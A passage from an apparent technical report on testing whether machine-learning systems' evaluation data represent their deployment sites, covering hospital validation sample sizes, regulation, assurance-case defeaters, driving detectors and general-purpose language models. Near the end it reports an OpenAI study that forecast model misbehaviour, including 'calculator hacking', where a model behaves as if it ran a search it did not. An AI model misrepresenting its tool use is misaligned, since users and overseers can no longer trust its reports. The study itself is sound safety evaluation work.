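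Counting patients instead of images, as in step 4, prevents false precision. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used 5,997 breast screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador. Of these, 149 showed cancer, and they included 337 images labelled as positive. The team calculated its statistical guarantee from exams because images of the same patient are not independent. Treating the 337 images as separate cancers would have made the margin of error on sensitivity look about a third narrower.

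### How many cases the test needs

To estimate a sensitivity of p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

positive cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139. At 1% prevalence, 139 positive cases take about 13,900 patients, or eight months of X-rays at this hospital. That is only the average. To be 95% sure of finding 139 positive cases, the hospital should plan for about 16,000 patients.

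The number of cases depends heavily on the question:

| Aim | Positive cases | Patients at 1% prevalence | Time at this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that sensitivity is below 85% when it is really 60% (90% chance of success) | 30 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 8 months |
| Show that sensitivity is above 85% when it is really 90% (80% chance of success) | 280 | 28,000 | 17 months |
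| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points in a subgroup with a tenth of the positive cases | 1,390 | 139,000 | 7 years |

Even small hospitals can test for large failures, like many of those described earlier. The first row shows that 30 positive cases are usually enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60%. A hospital with a fifth as many X-rays would collect that many in about nine months. It could use them to rule out a very large drop, but not to prove that a good model was good enough.

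With only 14 positive cases in the subgroup in the last row, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. A single hospital can rarely test a small subgroup precisely, so evidence about such groups has to come from shared data.

A rough check of calibration takes fewer labels than a precise estimate for a subgroup. Suppose the model's probabilities add up to 278 collapsed lungs among the 13,900 patients, and radiologists find 139. The ratio of actual to predicted cases is 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.58, so the probabilities are clearly too high on average. Checking whether they are equally wrong for low-risk and high-risk patients would take more cases.

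### What enriched sampling saves and what it biases

Labelling 13,900 X-rays is mostly a waste of effort, because about 13,760 of them show no collapsed lung. If each reading takes a minute and two radiologists read every X-ray, they would need about 460 hours in total. The hospital could instead search its archive for 139 positive cases and add 139 random negative ones, which the two radiologists could read in a total of about nine hours.

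Sensitivity, specificity and AUC would be unaffected if the positive and negative cases were random samples of their kinds, but positive predictive value would be badly wrong. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, positive predictive value is 90% in the enriched sample and about 8% in practice. The hospital can correct this by weighting the cases, as in the earlier example of foggy video frames, and must do the same for calibration.

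Archived positives are seldom a random sample of all positives, however, because they are the cases that doctors found. Suppose radiologists noticed 80% of collapsed lungs, and the model finds 95% of those and 70% of the ones they missed. Its true sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%, but testing it on archived positives would give 95%. An archive that goes back several years may also include images from scanners the hospital no longer uses.

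Another shortcut is to check every X-ray that the model flags during the silent run but only some of those it clears. Among 13,900 patients, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags about 1,500 X-rays, including 125 that show a collapsed lung, and clears 12,400, including 14 that also show one. If radiologists check all the flagged X-rays and a random 1,000 of the cleared ones, they will find about one of the 14 missed cases. Sensitivity then appears to be 99% instead of 90%, unless the analysis weights the 1,000 X-rays to represent all 12,400.

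Each cleared X-ray in the sample stands for about 12, and weighting it accordingly gives the right answer on average. But about three times in ten the radiologists would find no misses, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. One time in ten they would find at least three, and the estimate would be 77% or less. This design reduces the labelling by more than 80% and still estimates specificity well, but its estimate of sensitivity is nearly useless.

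A better plan is to check every X-ray that either the model or the original radiologist marked as positive, many of those that scored just below the threshold, and a smaller random sample of the rest. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that among the findings their models did not flag, misses tended to score closer to the threshold than correct negatives, and this closeness separated the two moderately well (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.84). The random sample is still needed to catch failures like the splinted wrists, where a model may give an obvious fracture a very low score.

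### Adapting a model that fails the test

A hospital whose test goes badly can sometimes have the model adapted instead of rejecting it:

| Change | What it can repair | Local labelled data | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many or too few flags, if the model still ranks patients well | About 140 positive cases to set sensitivity to within 5 points | Ordinary use if the maker's instructions allow the setting, otherwise a change to the device |
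| Recalibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Often a similar number, or only the local prevalence if nothing else differs | As for a new threshold |
| Retraining the last layer | Diseases that the network can represent but has not learned to name | Often hundreds of cases, and more for testing | Normally a change to the device |
| Full retraining | Images or diseases that the network represents badly | Often thousands of cases, and more for testing | A change to the device, and the most likely to need a new review |

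Estimates of how much data retraining needs are rough because the amount depends on the task. Google's dermatology model improved greatly when Rikhye and colleagues retrained its last layer with about 500 cases set aside from the clinics. Shafie and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a model, which dismisses mammograms that clearly show no cancer so that radiologists need not read them. With a target of catching 98% of cancers, the version trained on Newfoundland exams could dismiss 20% of Newfoundland exams, compared with 13% for a version trained on American and Australian exams. With a target of 95%, the figures were 22% and 20%, so local training helped more at the stricter target.

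Cases used to adapt a model can't also be used to test the adapted version. Youssef and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on the cases from its silent run, but a hospital that does this needs new cases to test the retrained model, because the earlier results no longer apply.

In the United States, the rules for changing a medical AI device depend on who makes the change and what the FDA has authorised. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan describes planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, though other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).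 McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* covers the final guidance of December 2024. The FDA issued a new version in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

A plan can provide for different changes at different sites, which makes it a practical legal route to local retraining. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it doesn't cover a hospital that retrains a purchased device by itself, and that hospital may take on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities.

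European law has a similar structure. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed it in advance. In both places, a hospital that wants a locally adapted model should therefore look for a vendor whose authorisation already covers the adaptation.

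### Warnings that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so hospitals would like a warning that works without them. The simplest way is to count the X-rays that the model flags. The model in the example flags 10.8%, or about six of the hospital's 55 daily X-rays. If the count tripled, as Mia's recall rate did in Grampian after the software upgrade, staff would notice within days.

The same count is nearly useless for detecting a loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the share of X-rays flagged would fall only from 10.8% to 10.5%, because 99% of patients do not have a collapsed lung. Distinguishing this drop from chance would take about 84,000 X-rays, or more than four years. In that time the model would miss about 250 collapsed lungs that it would have found at 90% sensitivity.

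Hospitals can also monitor the inputs, such as image brightness or patient age. A drift alarm is a good reason to label a new sample, but a poor substitute for doing so, because inputs and measured accuracy can change independently. A new scanner can alter every pixel without affecting accuracy, and a new labelling rule changes measured accuracy even when the images stay the same.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can reveal a model's errors. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Vendors offer these maps as a safeguard, assuming that a radiologist will notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of an image. If they are right, maps that highlight areas outside the chest should accompany wrong answers.

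The team trained two networks, of different designs, on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on held-out NIH X-rays and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and each network made 303,768 decisions in total. For each heat map, they divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. They then measured how often this ratio was higher for a correct flag than for a wrong one; chance would give 50%.

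The figure for the convolutional network was 48% at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The figure for the vision transformer was between 52% and 54% at all three. The networks' confidence, measured as the distance of a score from the threshold, did better in every comparison, at 61% to 69%. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based warning system calibrated at the NIH did not meaningfully improve the system at any hospital.

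The maps made the convolutional network's warnings worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, after allowing for confidence, so the warning system learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues think a different mix of diseases caused much of the reversal, although the labels and X-ray views also differed. A hospital could discover such a reversal only with its own labelled cases. Even when the researchers recalibrated the system with labels from each site, the maps did not help to identify wrong flags.

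The maps differed between hospitals, but these differences did not show whether a network had become less reliable. For the transformer, the maps became more concentrated for some diseases and less for others.

The study is strong evidence against treating a plausible heatmap as a sign that a finding is correct, although it summarised heatmaps in only one way and did not test radiologists, who might use them differently. The model's confidence is more useful but far from sufficient. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong, and 42% of the more confident half were still wrong.

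Labels would have been most useful for setting the thresholds. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the convolutional network detected 42% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema there was still 0.83. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use, as in step 7 of the test.

### What the rules require of hospitals

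Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, deployers such as hospitals must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. For medical devices, these duties should begin in August 2028 with the other high-risk rules.

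None of this explicitly requires a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients. But if the provider's instructions said that each site must check the threshold on a stated number of positive cases, a hospital would have to run that test to follow them.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the place of use. It also advises hospitals to determine whether a tool has been suitably tuned or tested on local data, monitor it more often the closer it is to clinical decisions, and arrange for vendors to tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned check. It gives no sample size, minimum performance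 or labelling method, so it does little to make different hospitals' tests comparable.

The guidance is voluntary, but Palmieri and colleagues expect it to affect lawsuits, because courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. Small hospitals that cannot afford to comply could therefore face legal risk, though courts may take their resources into account.

In 2026 CHAI followed the guidance with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one. The certificate covers a hospital's governance and monitoring, not individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is therefore not evidence that any particular model passed a local test.

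The American College of Radiology has set up the Assess-AI registry and the AI-Lab platform to help hospitals validate FDA-cleared algorithms and track their quality (Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*). A hospital could use a registry to see whether its flag rate differs from that of others with the same scanner, which it can't learn from its own data alone.

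The FDA may eventually ask for more monitoring. In September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. According to 24x7 magazine, the American Hospital Association replied that evaluation and monitoring should not be overly burdensome.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. These are the answers from those users:

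| | Tested all or most models | Tested some or a few | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

An earlier *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 data, quoted by Palmieri and colleagues, gave lower figures. It found that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested accuracy locally and 44% had tested for bias. These figures are close to the 2023 shares for "all or most models", so the two analyses probably differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

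Local testing was more common at hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). The researchers suggested that other hospitals might skip it because of cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentives, or a belief that it isn't required. Hospitals with the fewest resources may therefore rely on vendors' results, even though their patients and equipment may differ most from those at the hospitals where vendors test.

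The survey figures probably overstate how much protection patients have. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded, and usually one person answered for the hospital. The models covered included tools for billing and scheduling. A hospital that checked 30 positive cases once, several years ago, could truthfully give the same answer as one that checks 300 after every software update.

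## A representativeness argument that takes these failures into account

An assurance case has to connect the result of a local test to the decision to use the model. "The data are representative" is too vague to do this. A better claim states a level of performance at a named place, with the match between the data and that place as part of its support. For the invented wrist model, the claim might be that version 2, used on emergency patients at the clinic, finds at least 85% of scaphoid fractures, with or without splints, and flags no more than 12% of patients. If this were false, the clinic's staff could show it from their own cases.

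### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the model finds only 61% of the clinic's fractures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if images of the same patients had ended up in both the training and test sets, the hospital's 90% result would be weak evidence for the model, but the model might still be good.

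*Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters to hazards. Engineers already search for ways a system could do harm, and they should search as hard for ways their argument could be wrong. People who set out to prove a claim tend to collect evidence that supports it. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of this confirmation bias.

Each of the five premises can be rewritten so that a specific finding would defeat it:

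| Premise | Supporting evidence | Defeating finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developers have described the context of use | A survey of the site's equipment, software versions, people, labels and use of the output | The site uses something the description omits or gets wrong |
| 2. No known feature outside the description, and no unexplained difference between sites, changes performance by more than the tolerance | Paired tests of single features, and results by site after matching on the listed features | A new feature has a large effect, or matched sites still differ |
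| 3. The data match the context on the listed features and their combinations, or weights correct the difference | Counts from the site, with their margins of error | The site's mix would move the result beyond the tolerance, or the data lack a kind of case |
| 4. Test results predict results at the site | Results for each site, tests for site cues, and a local test before use | The local result misses the target, or the model responds to the source of the image |
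| 5. The context stays as described | Monitoring with stated thresholds, and notice of every change | A measurement crosses its threshold, or somebody changes the system without a new test |

### Measured features and site cues

Developers can test the new second premise because it no longer includes the claim that the list of features is complete. An expert's list is still a sensible place to start, although a list of weather, light and road types would have missed the size of American cars. Developers should then measure each feature's effect. A feature belongs in the description if it could use up much of the tolerance, or if it makes the model unacceptable for the cases that have it, however few.

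Comparing sites can reveal features that nobody has listed. Suppose a developer weights the results from two cities to the same mix of rain, fog and light, and the detector still finds 8% fewer signs in one of them, with a margin of error of two points. The cities must then differ either in some feature missing from the list or in their labels. This comparison is only possible if the developer reports results by site.

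Tests for site cues belong under the fourth premise. A developer can calculate how well an image's source alone predicts its label, as in the pneumonia study, and can edit only the background of images to see whether the model's answer changes. A probe's ability to recognise the site is weaker evidence.

### How close a match has to be

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, put a number on the third premise. They divide driving into categories, such as clear weather on an urban road at night in light traffic, and compare each category's share of the test data, π, with its share on the road, θ. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

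D = ½ Σ |π − θ|

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. If the model performs equally well within each category in both places, its overall result can differ by at most D times the gap between its best and worst categories. In the earlier example, fog made up 0.5% of the test frames and 10% of those in the valley, so D is 0.095. The detector found 96% of signs in clear air and 50% in fog, a gap of 46 points, so the bound is 4.4 points, and the overall result falls by exactly that much because there are only two categories.

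Nobody knows each category's true share on the road, so the method estimates the shares from a limited sample under a range of starting assumptions and gives D as an interval. A cautious developer would use the upper end. Even a small D is weak evidence of representativeness if the categories are poorly chosen.

### Triggers for withdrawing the claim

Evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change", according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world. An assurance case should therefore specify which changes, such as new scanner software, and which measurements suspend its claim.

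UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, offers a useful tool for this, the safety performance indicator. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes it as a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric may give early warning, as a count of the pedestrians that one sensor misses does, or it may measure harm already done, such as collisions (*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021)). In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) also use such measurements to revise the risk assessment behind the safety case, with an aircraft that taxies by itself as their example.

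### The British road-sign argument, rewritten

The published road-sign example can be restated in this form. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A target of 95% of frames has a gap in it. A detector that sees 19 signs in every frame and never sees the twentieth would meet it, and the car would drive past the twentieth. The car's decision software gets many frames of each sign, so what matters most is how often the detector misses a sign for too long. The rewritten top claim therefore adds a limit per sign, with an illustrative figure:

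On British public roads, in the listed conditions, with the stated camera, lens, mounting and software, the detector meets the three published requirements and completely misses at most 1 stop sign in 100.

The claims below support it. "Survives" means that the published evidence, if a real team had produced it, would still support the claim.

| | Claim | Published evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
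| 1.1 | The description lists conditions that affect detection on British roads | Six conditions, with ranges agreed with experts | Survives as a first list |
| 1.2 | It specifies the camera, lens, mounting position and software | Identical resolution and "comparable" performance | Fails, because it leaves out the lens and position |
| 2.1 | The team has measured the effect of each listed condition | An illustrative plot for fog | Needs a new test |
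| 2.2 | No other difference between the German and British images lowers detection by more than one point | None | Needs a new test |
| 3.1 | The car's camera gives images on which the detector works as well as on the old ones | The same comparison of cameras | Needs a new test |
| 3.2 | The data contain only signs found in Britain | A plan to remove the others | Survives once the team has done it |
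| 3.3 | The data show signs in British surroundings | Images from Germany | Fails |
| 3.4 | The test result reflects how common each condition is in Britain | Verification data with extra difficult cases | Fails without weights from British roads |
| 3.5 | Synthetic heavy rain affects the detector as real rain does | Synthetic images added to the data | Needs a new test |
| 3.6 | The labels are accurate | Trained staff and random checks of their work | Survives |
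| 4.1 | The developers have not seen the verification data | Separate collection and management | Survives |
| 4.2 | The detector responds to the sign and not to the junction around it | None | Needs a new test |
| 4.3 | The version installed in the car works as well as the original | A plan to repeat verification on the car's hardware | Survives once the team has done it |
| 4.4 | The detector meets the top claim at British junctions chosen at random | None | Needs a new test |
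| 5.1 | The team will withdraw the claim if the context changes | A log of assumptions and a requirement to monitor | Survives, but needs thresholds |

Claim 4.3 matters because the software library in the car stores the model's weights less precisely than the development library does. The published plan to repeat the verification is right, and engineers could apply the same reasoning to differences in camera and country.

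For claim 3.1, the team could mount both cameras on one car so that they record the same signs, streets and weather. Any difference in detection would then come from the cameras or their positions. For claim 4.2, the team could digitally remove stop signs from photographs of junctions. A detector that still detected a sign would be relying on the surroundings, and might miss signs in Britain, where the surroundings differ.

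For the drive that tests claim 4.4, the number of junctions matters more than the number of images, because the 60 or so frames a camera might take of one sign amount to little more than a single observation. If the detector does not completely miss any of 300 randomly chosen signs, the team can be 95% confident that it completely misses fewer than 1 in 100. The test would also need enough fog, rain and darkness to support the claim in those conditions, and 300 random visits probably would not include enough.

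For claim 5.1, the cars could compare their detections with a map of known stop signs, so the team would not have to pay for labelling. Suppose the team withdraws the claim whenever the fleet completely misses four or more signs in a batch of 100. With a true miss rate of 1 in 100, this would happen by chance in about 2% of batches. If the rate rose to 5 in 100, a single batch would lead to withdrawal about three times in four. The team should also suspend the claim after any change of camera, lens or detector software until it has repeated the affected tests.

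### A claim for one site

A hospital will usually do best with a claim about how the model performs at that hospital. The evidence is direct and doesn't require a complete list of features. However, this approach requires a labelled sample from every site, and more labels after each important change. It is weakest on rare cases, because a local sample may contain too few cancers on dark skin, or too few flooded roads, to show that the model fails on them.

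### A claim for a class of sites

A manufacturer would rather make one claim for a whole class of sites, such as all British hospitals with a certain scanner. This spreads the cost over many buyers, but the manufacturer has to define the class and test the model at many randomly chosen sites. It would need 59 sites without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that the model would fail at fewer than 5% of sites in the class.

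Even if a claim of this kind is true, any given buyer's site may be one of the 5%. A short local test for large failures removes much of that risk. The class can also change without anyone noticing, for instance when hospitals install new software on the same scanner.

### A claim that depends on runtime checks

Unlike a scanner, a car doesn't stay at one site. It may drive from a clear street into fog within a minute, so its developer may want a claim that holds only while the car recognises conditions in which the detector is known to work.

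Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how to calculate the performance half of such a claim. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as a rainy night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. Each record gives an estimated success rate and its uncertainty, which is large when there are few cases. If the system assigns 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry conditions, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry conditions. They then weight each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs to get an overall estimate.

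Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the validation images overall and 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimate the rate in fog at 25% and treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. That seems too mild, because the 95% confidence interval for 5 in 22 runs from about 8% to 45%. The detector is probably much worse in these conditions, unless most of the 22 people came from one or two unusual images.

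A claim based on these estimates also depends on the car recognising fog, and mistakes in doing so could be dangerous. When the researchers deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog record, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate. With the published counts, mislabelling 1% of the 4,242 clear-day cases as "fog at dawn or dusk" would add about 42 easy cases to the 22 hard ones and raise the measured success rate from 23% to about 50%.

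Old evidence causes a similar problem, because the method never discounts it. Suppose a detector succeeds in 95% of 10,000 trials, and a software update then lowers its success rate to 80%. After another 1,000 trials at the new rate, the combined estimate would still be nearly 94%. The developer would have to start a new record after each update, which fits the rule that a material change suspends the claim.

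The combinations of conditions multiply here too, so a realistic list of situations leaves many records almost empty. The overall estimate also assumes that the list is exhaustive, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge.

CUBICS estimates performance, and its developers leave runtime monitors to future work. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a monitor that could fill this gap. Its environmental guard checks whether conditions are suitable, and other guards check the system's health and behaviour. The monitor can also start a recovery action. Suppose foggy dawns and dusks make up 1% of driving and the environmental guard recognises 90% of them. The car would then rely on the detector in unrecognised fog for 0.1% of its driving. That is a large improvement, provided the guard does not depend on the same camera as the detector, since fog that prevents the detector from finding a pedestrian might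 also prevent the guard from recognising the fog. The car also needs a safe response for when the guard finds conditions unsuitable.

For vehicles, the best choice is probably a claim for a class of roads, combined with runtime checks for conditions known to be bad.

### What the standards would have exposed

Paterson and colleagues require developers using AMLAS to consider the gap between their samples and the real environment when they validate the data, and to justify the list of features. The published road-sign example nominally does both but omits the lens.

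ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, is more detailed about data. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote it, it defines representative data as data whose distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and is free of biases. They add that it leaves the boundaries between categories to other standards or to expert judgement, so a team could meet the definition for weather without considering car size. Developers must also link each AI safety requirement to dataset requirements, and vice versa (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026)). BSI, the British standards body, has published its own worked example of the specification, also for a traffic-sign detector.

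Independence, another of the nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 lists, is the one most likely to have exposed the failures in this report. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) says that splitting one video between training and test sets, or taking all the data from the same streets, violates independence. It cites work on two mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test drives revisited the same places. Scores fell significantly when researchers used different places for training and testing. The same rule would have required test images from another hospital for the chest X-ray study, which would have revealed the pneumonia network's weakness before anyone used it.

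ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. This search would quickly have revealed the car-size problem if it had included a foreign street, but not if it had been limited to bad weather.

UL 4600 approaches the gap through the safety case, for which it lists many points to address, some mandatory, and through indicators collected in use. Its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and the lists as non-exhaustive. Indicators would have been the best protection against the changes that came after launch. A threshold on the recall rate would have flagged the mammography upgrade in Grampian within weeks, and one on passing stopped school buses could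 have flagged Waymo's fault after the first few violations. Indicators reveal such problems only after they have occurred on the road or in the clinic.

The conditions a vehicle is designed for also differ from those it will meet, and another standard, ISO 34503, treats the two as separate domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure representativeness only where these domains overlap. If the developer has excluded flooded roads from the design conditions, the calculation would therefore omit them, although a car may still reach one. For such cases, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, sets the objective that the wider system must tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training data.

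Several of these requirements would have led a good team to the right test, but none would have done so reliably, because the team still chooses the categories, triggering conditions and thresholds.

### Whether the doubt has only moved

A sceptic could object that the new argument is no improvement, because it only replaces the need for a complete list of features with the need for a complete list of defeaters, and nobody can prove either list complete. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a similar regress, an "uncertainty escalator", in which every statement of confidence depends on further knowledge that may also be doubtful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that some doubt comes from circumstances outside the developer's control.

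The objection is correct that the new list may also be incomplete, but an omission matters less in the new argument. In the old argument, an unlisted splint made the conclusion false without affecting the evidence. In the new one, the local test draws fractures at random, so splints lower the result even if nobody has listed them. The staff would then know not to rely on the model, even if they didn't know why it had failed. The new argument still has a serious gap, though a much smaller one, because it does not cover problems that are too rare for the local sample or that appear later and affect nothing the site monitors.

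A more practical worry is that teams will fill the list with doubts they can easily dismiss. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor documentation lets people game audits and project false confidence. After reviewing 46 papers, they propose a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the doubt and why, where it applies, how the team dealt with it, what risk remains and what would reopen it. The card for the synthetic rain, for example, would name the detector version, the comparison with real rain and the size of any remaining difference. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but left user studies to later work, so it is not yet known whether the cards help reviewers find more defeaters.

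Comparing two separate reviews gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters are missing from the list. Suppose two teams review the road-sign argument separately. One finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are found by both. If the teams worked independently and every defeater were equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four would remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same obscure ones.

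## General-purpose models with no defined deployment site

The developer of a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, has no specific deployment site to describe, whereas a hospital that buys a fracture model can describe its patients, scanners and staff. Users choose the language model's tasks after its release, and the same model may draft a discharge letter, repair a database and plan a wedding within the same minute. The first premise of the representativeness argument, that the developers have described the context of use, is therefore false, and the later premises have no context to refer to.

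Paterson and colleagues exclude general-purpose models from their account of AMLAS. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why conventional safety cases fit these models badly in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Such cases assume that engineers build a system to a specification, identify its hazards in advance and keep the approved version fixed. But developers of general-purpose models discover many capabilities only after training, and often have no settled right answer to test against.

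When a general-purpose model has no defined deployment site, its developers can evaluate it on a sample of real usage or test the worst case. They can also make claims only about the model's capabilities, or leave claims about how it performs at a particular site to whoever deploys it there.

### Sampling real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can treat its own traffic as the deployment site. OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The team drew random user messages from conversations with an existing model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The team used the share of bad replies as its forecast, then checked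 the forecast after release by running the same grading model on real traffic. Users never saw the test replies, so the method resembles a hospital's silent run.

A big advantage of the simulation is that nobody has to list the features that matter, just as with a random sample of a clinic's own patients. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The simulation would also have exposed "calculator hacking" before release. A model doing this uses its web browser for arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

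The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but forecasts that were all three times too low would have had a correlation of 1, so the result mostly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviours from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and actually occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

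The sample also left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from enterprise accounts, other companies' software and the coding agent Codex. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests, and an unreleased model could do real damage. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids.

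A more basic limit is that simulations can miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a case. A service with a billion conversations a week would have about 100 cases a week. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting with weights, but this requires knowing which conversations are risky.

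Outsiders can rarely check any of this because user conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An independent auditor could use WildChat to spot large problems, though nobody has shown that the method works for other companies' models.

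Anthropic has used its traffic mainly to describe what people do with its models. Its Clio system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024), has a model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts see patterns instead of private text. In a million conversations, the largest group, web and mobile app development, made up only about a tenth. Such a breakdown is the closest thing a general-purpose model has to a site description, but topics may be the wrong features to match. Two coding requests can differ greatly in risk if one asks for an explanation and the other gives the model access to a company's servers.

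### Past usage as a moving target

New tools, world events and the school calendar change what people ask models. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions in those months. Anthropic's Economic Index reported in September 2025 that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

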